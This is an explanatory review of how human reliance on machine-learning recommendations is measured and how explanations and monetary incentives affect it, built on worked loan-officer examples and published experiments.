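# How machine-learning explanations and monetary incentives shape human reliance on AI recommendations

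## What does it mean to rely on a model's recommendation, and how is it measured?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. Machine-learning models are programs that find patterns in past cases and use them to make predictions about new ones. Hospitals, schools, businesses and courts use such models but usually leave the final decision to a person, hoping the person will catch the model's mistakes.

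Relying on a model's recommendation means letting it shape the final decision. For example, a loan officer might see a prediction that an applicant will default, which amounts to a recommendation to refuse the loan. She can accept the recommendation, or override it and lend. If the model gives a numerical estimate of the risk, she can also rely on it partly by moving her own estimate towards it, such as from 10% to 20% when the model's estimate is 30%.

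Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define the usual terms. Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's correct recommendations and overriding its wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. The researchers describe overreliance as the most frequent error in experiments and attribute it partly to the effort of checking. Complementarity means that the person and model together do better than either would alone.

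### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Suppose the officer works through 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. The model is right about 80 of them. She accepts 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she agrees with the model in 88 cases out of 100. Her overreliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her underreliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always yields the right decision, and she finishes with 76 + 8 = 84 correct. In general, for a two-answer task:

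final accuracy = share of right recommendations × (1 − underreliance) + share of wrong recommendations × (1 − overreliance)

The person's accuracy here is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84. With four possible answers it would be lower, because a person can override a wrong recommendation and still choose a wrong answer.

We can learn very little from the 88% agreement rate alone. An officer who accepted all 80 right recommendations and only 8 wrong ones would also agree with the model 88% of the time, and would get 92 decisions right. An officer who accepted 70 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones would have the same agreement rate but get only 72 decisions right, eight fewer than if the bank always followed the model.

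The overreliance rate is also misleading on its own. An officer who overrode every recommendation would have an overreliance rate of zero and an accuracy of 20%. Yet many experiments don't report both overreliance and underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some objective way. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance.

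*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers keep the two rates apart, while others take their sum or ratio. If the rates are pooled and the model is right 80% of the time, right recommendations make up four-fifths of the score, so anything that makes people accept more recommendations, right or wrong, will tend to raise it. For example, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the pooled rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong recommendations 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as an improvement in telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

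### What a first answer adds

The loan officer made 84 correct decisions with the model's help, while the model alone made 80. This counts as complementarity only if she would have made fewer than 84 correct decisions alone, which we don't yet know. The overreliance rate is ambiguous for the same reason. The 12 wrong recommendations she accepted may have led her to abandon 12 right answers, or she might have made the same 12 mistakes without them.

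Many experiments therefore ask participants for an answer before showing them the recommendation, then let them revise it. Psychologists call this two-step design a judge-advisor system. Suppose the officer, Marta, has a colleague, Owen, whose final results are identical to hers. On the 80 applications that the model gets right, both initially get 20 wrong and then correct 16 of them. They differ on the 20 applications that the model gets wrong. Marta's first answer is wrong on 12 of them and right on 8, and she changes none. Owen's first answer is right on all 20, but he switches to the model's wrong answer on 12.

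| | Marta | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct, of 100 | 68 | 80 |
| Final answers correct, of 100 | 84 | 84 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 60% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 40% |
| Switch fraction | 57% | 70% |

The measures in the last three rows require the person to give an answer before seeing the model's recommendation. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the two "relative" measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the model's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the model was right (16 of 20 for both officers). Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the model was wrong (8 of 8 for Marta, 8 of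 20 for Owen). The switch fraction is the share of all initial disagreements in which the person switched to the model's answer, whether or not the model was right.

So the model caused none of Marta's errors and 12 of Owen's, though both have the same conventional overreliance rate. The newer measures also have weaknesses. They exclude the 12 errors Marta shared with the model, even though the bank loses money on those loans. They also quickly end up with small denominators. Marta's 100%, for example, is based on eight applications.

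Researchers can still measure agreement, accuracy, overreliance and underreliance when participants see the recommendation from the start. If a separate group does the task without the model, they can also estimate the average effect of having one. But they cannot tell which individual decisions the recommendation changed. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) make this their main objection to measures based on a single answer given after seeing the recommendation. Most of the field seems to agree, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with two or more steps. Four used a one-step procedure, some of them alongside a longer one.

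A drawback of the two-step design is that answering first changes how people behave. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, adopted it partly because earlier work had found that it reduces overreliance. Such experiments therefore probably understate overreliance in offices where people see the prediction as soon as they open a file.

Another variant saves time by showing the recommendation only when it contradicts the participant's first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used this variant for a yes-or-no task after a trial with ten students, none of whom changed an answer that the model had confirmed. Ten students is a small sample, though the result is unsurprising. Participants also get extra information in this variant, because they learn that any recommendation they see disagrees with their answer.

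### Relying at the wrong rate, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the conventional definitions mix up two failings. A person may follow the model too often or too rarely, or may follow it about as often as is sensible but in the wrong cases. To separate these failings, they compare the real person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible.

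They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the model's answer, given that it differs from the person's own first answer. If the two answers match, there is no choice to make. In a two-answer task, the reliance level is the switch fraction from the table. By their definition, a person overrelies when this level is above the ideal decision-maker's and underrelies when it is below.

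They then compute four scores, each in units of payoff. For the loan officers, the payoff can be the number of correct decisions out of 100.

The *baseline* is the better of two blind policies, always following the model or always keeping one's first answer. The *benchmark* is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who looks at each case and picks whichever of the two answers is likelier to be right. The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach if forced to accept the model's answer exactly as often as the real person did. The fourth score is the one the person actually achieved. Two losses follow:

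reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the ideal decision-maker can always tell which of two conflicting answers is right.

| | Marta | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 80 |
| Benchmark | 88 | 100 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 84 | 92 |
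| Actual score | 84 | 84 |
| Ideal reliance level | 71% | 50% |
| Actual reliance level | 57% | 70% |
| Reliance loss | 50% | 40% |
| Discrimination loss | 0% | 40% |

Marta underrelies on the model and would do better by trusting it more. She disagreed with it 28 times and switched to its answer only 16 times, although it was right in 20 of those cases. Yet by the conventional count, she accepted 60% of its wrong recommendations. Guo and colleagues address this kind of contradiction, in which teams that do worse than the model alone appear to underrely on it while the standard rates indicate overreliance. Owen follows the model too often, which accounts for half of his loss. The other half comes from switching to its answer on the wrong files. If he had switched just as often but on the files where switching would help most, he would have got 92 decisions right instead of 84.

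Measuring reliance mistakes by their effect on payoffs also avoids exaggerating small ones. If the person and the model were both guessing, any level of reliance would earn the same payoff, so a gap between the actual and ideal levels would not reduce it.

The framework changed the interpretation of three published experiments. In a study by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was so much better at this than they were that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, leaving little room for complementarity whatever the explanation. Bansal and colleagues (2021) used law-school admission questions on which people and the model were about equally good, and suspected that overreliance was cancelling the benefit of explanations. Participants did follow the model too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from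 misjudging which recommendations to accept. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people to predict re-arrest, and had some of them give their own answer before seeing the model's. Raw performance was similar in the two groups. Measured against the benchmarks, people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss, so answering first seems to have improved how often they followed the model without helping them choose when to follow it.

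The estimated discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. The main reanalysis assumes that every outcome can be known from the details of the case, which sets the benchmark too high and counts some unavoidable errors against people. Guo and colleagues' conclusions held when they used a lower estimate of the benchmark, based on the best choice for each group of similar cases. The framework also does not show whether someone misjudged the model or their own ability. It assumes a choice between two answers, so it fits numerical estimates poorly, because people often settle on a number between the two.

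### When the recommendation is a number

For numerical answers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (recommendation − first answer)

Suppose the officer must estimate what percentage of a defaulted loan the bank will recover. Her first answer is 40, the model recommends 60, and she settles on 55. The weight she gives the recommendation is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, meaning she moved three-quarters of the way from her first answer to the model's. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the recommendation, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

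*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people average their own figure and the model's according to how precise they believe each to be, a weight of *w* on the model's figure implies they believe it is *w* / (1 − *w*) times as precise as their own. The officer's weight of 0.75 therefore means she treats the model's figure as three times as precise as hers.

The ratio is undefined when the recommendation equals the first answer. When the two are close, small changes in the final answer change the ratio greatly. For example, a first answer of 40, a recommendation of 41 and a final answer of 43 give a weight of 3. The weight is negative when people move away from the recommendation. *Advice Taking When the Stakes Are High* (2025) cites an estimate that the weight falls outside the range from zero to one in perhaps less than 5% of cases.

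If participants don't give an answer before seeing the model's recommendation, researchers can only measure how close the final answer is to the model's. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone may end up close because the recommendation moved them a long way, or because they were nearly there to begin with. The weight of advice is high in the first case and low in the second.

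People generally move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, by Bailey and colleagues (2023), pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, covering advice in general and not only advice from AI. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those described favourably. Such averages can hide very different behaviour, since a mean of 0.4 could come from everyone moving 40% of the way or from four people in ten copying the advice outright while the rest ignore it. The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether moving improved the estimate. The officer's shift from 40 to 55 makes the estimate more accurate if the true figure is 58, but less accurate if it is 42.

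### Trust is a different thing

Reliance is what people do with a model's recommendation, while trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they believe in a system or intend to use it. A person may distrust a model but follow it anyway because she has no time to check, or praise a model mainly because it tends to agree with her.

People's reported trust in a model is only loosely related to how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire on trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the model, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A rise in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that people rely on the model more, and it doesn't show whether they rely on the right recommendations.

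### The explanations and the pay

An explanation is information shown with a recommendation that is meant to say why the model gave it. The loan officer might see any of several kinds:

- Feature weights list how much each fact about the applicant, such as income or missed payments, pushed the prediction up or down.
- Similar examples show earlier applicants who resembled this one, together with what the model predicted for them or how their loans turned out.
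- Highlighted evidence marks the parts of the file that counted most, such as particular phrases in a bank reference.
- Predicted outcomes show what the model expects to follow from each choice, for instance the likely repayment under a smaller loan.
- Written reasons put the case for the recommendation in ordinary sentences.

Many explanations come from a second, simpler calculation that approximates the model after the fact. Casolin and colleagues note that this simplification makes the explanations easier to follow but loses information. An explanation can therefore be wrong when the recommendation is right, or look convincing when the recommendation is wrong.

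Pay varies at least as much. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers that used paid online participants. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment and 52 a bonus, but researchers seldom explained how they chose the amounts. Fixed pay is the same however well participants do, while performance pay depends on the accuracy of their final decisions. The simplest performance pay is a small sum per correct answer, such as 5 cents for each correctly labelled review. Other schemes pay only above a threshold, such as a $5 bonus for accuracy over 65%. In a tournament, participants compete for a prize, as when researchers rewarded the two who had made the most virtual money. Some schemes also penalise mistakes, such as one that paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one.

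*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) observes that performance pay normally doesn't depend on how a person reached the answer. At 5 cents per correct decision, an officer who copies all 100 of the model's answers earns $4.00, while Marta, who reads every file, earns $4.20.

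## Why would a sensible person accept a recommendation they could have improved on?

Marta earns 20 cents more than an officer who copies every answer, but she has to read 100 loan files to do so. If each file takes her a minute, the extra work pays 12 cents an hour. Unless she has another reason to care about the result, copying is the sensible choice, even though it would give the bank four more bad decisions.

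According to the cost-benefit account of overreliance, people weigh the effort of a task against the benefit of a better answer, and accept the recommendation when the effort isn't worth it. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this idea from behavioural economics. They count time and mental effort as costs, and include both money and professional accomplishment among the benefits. They don't assume that anyone weighs these consciously. As everyday evidence, they point out that people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, and that people override a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. A careless reply could do damage, and a misunderstood request is easy to spot.

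### The acceptance rule

*When Thinking Pays Off* turns this comparison into a rule. It builds on a model from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in which a person sees a recommendation and either accepts it as it stands or ignores it and solves the task alone. The rule uses five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the recommendation is right.
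- P_H is the probability that the person would be right working alone.
- γ is the reward for a right final answer.
- β is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ is the cost of the effort of solving the task, in the same units as the reward.

Accepting takes no effort, so the four possible payoffs are:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | γ | −β |
| Solve | γ − λ | −β − λ |

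Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the expected value of each choice:

accept: P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β = P_AI·(γ + β) − β

solve: P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ = P_H·(γ + β) − β − λ

The person accepts when the upper line is at least as large as the lower one. The −β cancels, and dividing by (γ + β) leaves:

accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Without the last term, the person would accept a recommendation only when the model was at least as likely to be right as they were. The last term lowers that threshold, so the person can accept a recommendation even when the model is less likely to be right. The term shrinks as the stakes grow, but it disappears only if solving the task takes no effort.

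Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time alone and the model is right 70% of the time. Solving a task takes effort the person values at 1 cent, and there is no penalty for mistakes. With a reward of 6 cents for a correct answer, the threshold for accepting the model's recommendation is 0.80 − 1/6, or about 0.63. The model's accuracy is above that, so the person accepts. Accepting earns 4.2 cents on average, while solving earns 3.8 cents after subtracting effort. Over 100 tasks, the person gets about 70 right instead of 80 but is still better off. With a reward of 60 cents, the threshold rises to about 0.78, and the person solves the task because solving earns 47 cents after effort and accepting earns 42. The choice changes at a reward of 10 cents, where ten extra percentage points of accuracy are worth 1 cent, the same as the effort.

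One cent is a low value for λ, the cost of effort, because at $12 an hour it pays for only three seconds of work. If the task took half a minute, λ would be 10 cents, and a 6-cent reward could not cover it, however poor the model was.

Bansal and colleagues set the reward for a right answer at 1 and the penalty for a wrong one at 1 or more. In one of their examples, a person who never makes a mistake spends half a unit of effort on each task they do themselves and loses one unit for a wrong answer. This person should accept any recommendation with at least a 75% chance of being right, and so will let through some errors they would have caught by doing the task themselves.

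The rule uses the person's own stake in the answer. A bad loan may cost the bank thousands of dollars, but if the officer loses only 6 cents, 6 cents goes into the formula. *When Thinking Pays Off* names medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as fields where the gap may be wide, because heavy caseloads make it hard to put effort into each case and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgment.

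The rule can't be only about money, though. Under flat pay with no penalty, solving the task yourself takes effort and earns nothing extra, so a person who cared only about money would accept every recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid a flat fee in several of their maze experiments and still found that overreliance varied with the effort involved. Their participants must have valued a right answer apart from the pay.

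The rule also assumes that people know both probabilities. Suppose the person above believes she is right 90% of the time but is actually right 80% of the time. At 6 cents her threshold becomes about 0.73, so she solves the task. Her overconfidence costs her 0.4 cents but gives her employer a better decision. Explanations may change such beliefs. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, found that explanations helped people judge their own ability, mostly by reducing overconfidence when the model's logic differed from theirs. People then delegated more tasks to the model, and did so more effectively. But the person in this example is better than the model, so judging her ability correctly would lead her to accept more recommendations and get fewer answers right.

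### Checking instead of solving

People often check a recommendation first and work out their own answer only if they find something wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues include this checking in their account but give no formula for it, and the acceptance rule leaves it out. The extension below is not from the literature, and nobody has tested it in this form.

Let checking cost *v*, the verification cost, and let it catch a wrong recommendation with probability *d*. Assume that it never raises a false alarm about a right one. Checking then changes the outcome only if the model is wrong and the person notices, which happens with probability (1 − P_AI)·*d*. In that case the person solves the task and expects P_H·(γ + β) − β − λ, where accepting would have brought −β. The improvement is P_H·(γ + β) − λ, so:

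gain from checking over accepting = (1 − P_AI)·*d*·[P_H·(γ + β) − λ] − *v*

With the same numbers as before, the gains over simply accepting are, in cents:

| | Reward of 6 cents | Reward of 60 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Check costs 1 cent, catches half of errors | −0.43 | 6.05 |
| Check costs 0.25 cents, catches half of errors | 0.32 | 6.80 |
| Check costs 1 cent, catches 90% of errors | 0.03 | 11.69 |
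| Solve without checking | −0.40 | 5.00 |

People have more reason to check a recommendation when checking is easier or the reward is higher. An explanation can make checking easier in two ways, and the size of the reward affects each differently. If the explanation only saves time, it makes checking worth 0.75 cents more at either reward. That is enough to change the decision at 6 cents, but at 60 cents the person would have checked anyway. If the explanation makes errors easier to see, its value grows with the reward, from 0.46 cents at the lower reward to 5.64 cents at the higher one. An explanation and a bonus therefore reinforce each other most clearly when the explanation exposes errors that people would otherwise miss even when they look.

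People have less reason to check a more accurate model because it makes fewer errors. If the model were right 95% of the time, even the quarter-cent check would lose money at a 6-cent reward. A person who had been catching half of the errors would stop checking and catch none. Their overreliance rate would rise to 100%, but their final accuracy would also rise, from 82% to 95%. This is a good reason not to compare overreliance rates across models of different accuracy.

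The formula doesn't account for two-answer tasks or false alarms. In a two-answer task, spotting an error reveals the right answer, so the term in square brackets becomes γ + β. False alarms have the opposite effect, because after each one the person has to solve the task and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. A more accurate model gives more right answers, so there are more chances for a false alarm.

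The extension also helps explain why Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that explanations should reduce overreliance more on harder tasks. Without an explanation, the only way to check a route through a maze may be to solve the maze, which takes more effort as the maze gets larger. A highlighted path keeps that effort low. They suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved hardly any work. For example, one task asked people to estimate the calories in a meal from a photo, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Adding these up took about as much effort as judging the whole meal.

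### Limited attention

The acceptance rule treats effort as all or nothing. Economists use a more flexible approach called rational inattention, in which a person decides how closely to look, and a closer look takes more effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply it to a person who gets accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine without mental effort. They prove that the machine's information always improves overall accuracy but can make certain errors, such as false positives, more common. It can also make people work harder when they are already most short of time or attention.

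Their follow-up, *Beyond the Black Box*, adds explanations. A model is either good, in which case it is always right, or poor, in which case it guesses. The person doesn't know which, and the explanation is a clue. After seeing the recommendation and the explanation, the person either decides at once or studies the case further. If a right answer is worth 1 and each unit of information costs *k*, they decide at once when they are at least this sure:

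e^(1/*k*) / (e^(1/*k*) + 1)

For *k* = 0.5, the threshold is 88%. A person who is less sure than that studies the case just enough to be right 88% of the time on average.

Suppose a loan applicant is equally likely to repay or default, and the model is equally likely to be perfect or guessing at random. The recommendation alone makes the loan officer 75% sure, so she reads the file. Now add an explanation that correctly indicates which kind of model it is 70% of the time. If it indicates that the model is perfect, she is 85% sure. She reads less of the file, but her accuracy doesn't change. If the explanation is correct 90% of the time, the same indication makes her 95% sure, and she accepts the recommendation without reading the file.

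An explanation that always revealed the model's quality would raise her accuracy from 88% to 94%. By the paper's formulas, cases in which she accepts a wrong recommendation would fall from 9.9% of all cases to 3.0%, but cases in which she rejects a right one would rise from 2.0% to 3.0%. Even an honest explanation can therefore increase underreliance, because once she knows that a model is guessing, she goes by her own reading of the file and rejects some guesses that happen to be right.

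Such an explanation can also add to her work. An officer with a complicated file and little time might have accepted the recommendation after a quick look. If the explanation shows that the recommendation is probably a guess, she has to go back to the file. *Beyond the Black Box* finds that such explanations add work when people are pressed for time, the task is complex and they already doubt the model, which is when they would most want help.

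Stakes work differently in the limited-attention model than in the checking formula. Doubling the reward halves *k* relative to the reward and raises the threshold from 88% to 98%. The officer whom a good explanation had made 95% sure would now read the file anyway, so the explanation no longer affects her accuracy. In general, explanations make more difference in this model when stakes are low. The two predictions differ because the checking formula assumes that a person misses a fixed share of errors however much money is involved, while the limited-attention model assumes that she can always find more by looking harder. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the task, since more effort will solve a maze but won't help someone judge a medical scan they were never trained to read.

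Boyacı and colleagues also consider explanations that take effort to understand. If getting a unit of information from the explanation takes as much effort as getting it from the case itself, the explanation doesn't help, and above some level of effort the person does better to skip it. They illustrate this with the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a highlighted path is easy to follow but a long list of directions such as "left" and "up" is not. All these results are mathematical and assume ideally rational people, so they show what sensible behaviour would look like but not whether anyone behaves that way.

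### Anchoring, fast thinking and signs of competence

Psychologists have other explanations for overreliance, and in these people don't weigh effort against reward at all.

Anchoring means starting from the first answer one sees and adjusting too little, and it can affect even someone who works hard. A loan officer who sees "default" before opening the file may read every page and still notice mainly the missed payments. An explanation that lists the missed payments would make this worse. *Knowing (Not) to Know* cites earlier work in which explanations led to this kind of confirmatory thinking.

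People overrely less when they answer before seeing the recommendation. Anchoring seems to explain this, but the cost-benefit account explains it too. Once people have solved the task, accepting the recommendation saves them no effort, so they should switch only if they think the model is more likely to be right. The cost-benefit account can't easily explain overreliance that remains after a first answer. Owen had already done the work when he gave up 12 right answers for the model's wrong ones. Either seeing the model's answers swayed him, or he thought the model was more likely to be right.

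The fast-thinking account comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking and which Vasconcelos and colleagues trace to Tversky and Kahneman. Accepting a plausible recommendation is a quick response, and a person may do it before considering whether to think harder. If so, high stakes and expertise offer limited protection. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put the rate of diagnostic error in medicine at around 10–15% and attribute three-quarters of those errors to cognitive factors. Doctors presumably care whether they are right, so a lack of incentive is unlikely to explain all of these errors, though time pressure may explain some.

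Supporters of this view can also point to "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they see an explanation. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, it reduced overreliance but also reduced acceptance of correct recommendations. They argue that forcing people to think changes how much effort each option takes, which would make the result compatible with their own account. That seems fair, but then we can't use the experiment to choose between the two accounts.

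Finally, people may take an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, whatever the explanation contains. This can be reasonable. Someone who can't judge the details may still think that a model able to give reasons is better than one that can't, just as a patient may trust a doctor who explains a diagnosis. In the acceptance rule, the explanation raises the person's estimate of P_AI. If that estimate exceeds P_H, the person accepts at any reward, because the threshold is never higher than P_H. More money can't correct a mistaken belief about whether the person or the model is more accurate, although it may encourage people to check.

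An experiment with 257 medical students fits this account well. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid the students for 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the average gain would be about 2.5 points, which would hide the harm. Anchoring would produce much the same pattern, so the result doesn't rule it out.

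### What would tell the accounts apart

| Account | Effect of explanations | Effect of performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| Effort against reward | Less overreliance if they make errors cheaper or easier to find, otherwise little change | Less overreliance, if the pay is large enough to cover the effort |
| Limited attention | Weak ones save effort only. Strong ones reduce overreliance and somewhat increase underreliance | People look harder, and explanations matter less |
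| Anchoring | People stay closer to the recommendation, right or wrong | Little change, since effort starts from the same anchor |
| Fast thinking | Little change or more acceptance, unless something makes people stop and read | Little change, unless the pay prompts deliberate thought |
| Signs of competence | More acceptance of right and wrong recommendations alike | Little change where people think the model is better than they are |

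These accounts can all be true of different people, or of the same person at different times, but some experiments distinguish them better than others. One approach is to give everyone the same information in forms that take more or less effort to use, such as a highlighted path and written directions. If people overrely less with the easier form, effort matters, because both forms are equally good evidence that the model is competent. Measuring acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately also helps, because an explanation that increases both is probably just making the model more persuasive.

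Experiments on pay are harder to interpret. A bonus that reduces overreliance supports the cost-benefit account, but one that doesn't leaves the account standing, because the bonus may have been too small to justify the effort. In the worked example, raising the reward from 2 cents to 8 would change nothing, because the person starts solving the task only above 10. Researchers can't observe this threshold directly because, as *When Thinking Pays Off* acknowledges, effort and accuracy are hard to measure and vary between people and tasks. A convincing test therefore needs several levels of pay, far enough apart that at least one should justify the effort.

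## Do explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones?

An explanation helps people judge recommendations if it widens the gap between how often they accept right ones and wrong ones. Explanations that show feature weights, similar examples or predicted outcomes have mostly failed to do this. In most experiments accuracy stayed about the same, and in several, people who saw these explanations accepted wrong recommendations more often.

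The experiments in this section date from about 2019 to 2024 and used models that sorted cases into categories or estimated prices. These models couldn't describe their reasoning in words, so researchers used separate methods to explain them. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The user sees the weights in that sum, called feature weights. Another method, SHAP, estimates how much each fact contributes to the prediction, using a technique for dividing credit among members of a team. A third, called anchors, gives a rule such as "two missed payments and a low income", chosen so that changing the other facts would leave the prediction the same.

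Explanation methods such as LIME describe the model's calculation but don't test whether it is sound. If a model gives too much weight to missed payments, LIME will show that they mattered a lot. A loan officer will recognise this as a mistake only if she already knows that missed payments should matter less.

### Predictions help, but explaining them adds little

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 300 online workers, each paid a flat $4. Half judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and half judged whether people had high incomes. In each half, a third saw only the facts of each case, a third also saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the facts, the prediction and an anchor rule explaining it. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had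 been right. The model was right about 69% of the time on reoffending and 84% on income.

Participants who saw the income predictions did better than those who saw none, but adding the rule made no significant difference. When predicting reoffending, people were right about 64% of the time without the model, and neither the predictions nor the rules changed this significantly. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when the model was mistaken, but the rules didn't significantly improve it. The paper plots acceptance of correct and wrong predictions for the two groups combined, so it gives no separate overreliance rate for people who saw the rules.

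Only 10 of the 100 participants who saw predictions alone were more accurate than the model on their cases, compared with 4 of the 100 who also saw rules. The rules didn't noticeably change how long people spent on each case. Perhaps many participants barely read the rules, and with flat pay they had little financial reason to.

Alufaisan and colleagues point out that if their only comparison had been between explained predictions and no predictions, they would have seen a clear improvement on the income task and might have credited the explanations. The group that saw predictions without explanations showed that nearly all of the benefit could have come from the predictions.

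Bansal, Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In addition to the law-school admission questions, the study had people judge whether reviews were positive. The researchers were concerned that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the model was better than the people using it, so they matched the models' accuracy to their participants'. People working with the model did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase the advantage. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

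### More acceptance of wrong recommendations

Predicted outcomes seem like they should be more useful than feature weights, because they give a lender the model's forecast for each choice. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested them in a pilot study with 121 online participants. Each participant decided whether to lend on 12 real loan applications. The model's recommendation was right for eight and wrong for four. Participants earned $1.50 plus 4 cents for each correct decision. The researchers judged correctness by an estimate of the better option, because nobody can observe the outcome of the choice a lender didn't make.

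| Shown with the recommendation | Accepted right recommendations | Accepted wrong recommendations | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.8% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Feature weights | 81.6% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Predicted outcomes | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |

The 79.8% and 81.6% figures are calculated from the accuracies and overreliance rates in the paper. Acceptance of both correct and wrong recommendations was higher with predicted outcomes, but the increase was larger for wrong ones. The difference in overreliance was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the pilot does little more than justify a larger study.

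Most of the increase came from recommendations to refuse a loan. When the model predicted a loss, participants followed it 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those who saw no explanation, though this difference also fell short of significance (p = 0.08). When it predicted a profit, they followed it about as often as the other groups did. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this from prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. A figure in dollars may therefore make a mistaken recommendation to refuse more persuasive without making it easier to check.

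The feature weights in this pilot were unlikely to help people identify which of the 12 recommendations were wrong, because they were the same for every applicant. They showed how much each fact affected the model's recommendations overall.

Casolin and colleagues gave people explanations that did change from case to case. Their 274 participants, mostly students and online workers, identified birds in 12 photographs with the help of a reference picture of each species. They answered first, then saw the model's answer and could revise their own. The model was right on 7 of the 12, about as often as the participants on their own. The researchers told participants that the model's accuracy was similar to an average person's.

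One group saw only the model's answer. Another saw the photograph with highlighting on the parts that influenced the model. A third saw the two training photographs that the model treated as most similar, without species names, and a fourth saw those photographs with highlighting. The table gives the average for each group.

| Shown with the recommendation | Switched to the model's right answer after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer when the model was wrong | Final accuracy |
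|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 11.2% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 16.3% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 20.7% | 65.4% |
| Examples with highlighting | 50.4% | 27.3% | 63.4% |

Participants who saw examples changed their answers more often, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. When the researchers combined the two groups that saw examples, these participants gave up right answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation, and accepted corrections significantly more often than people who saw highlighting alone. The analysis was exploratory and the differences in final accuracy are small, but the table contains no evidence that any of the explanations made people better at judging the model's recommendations.

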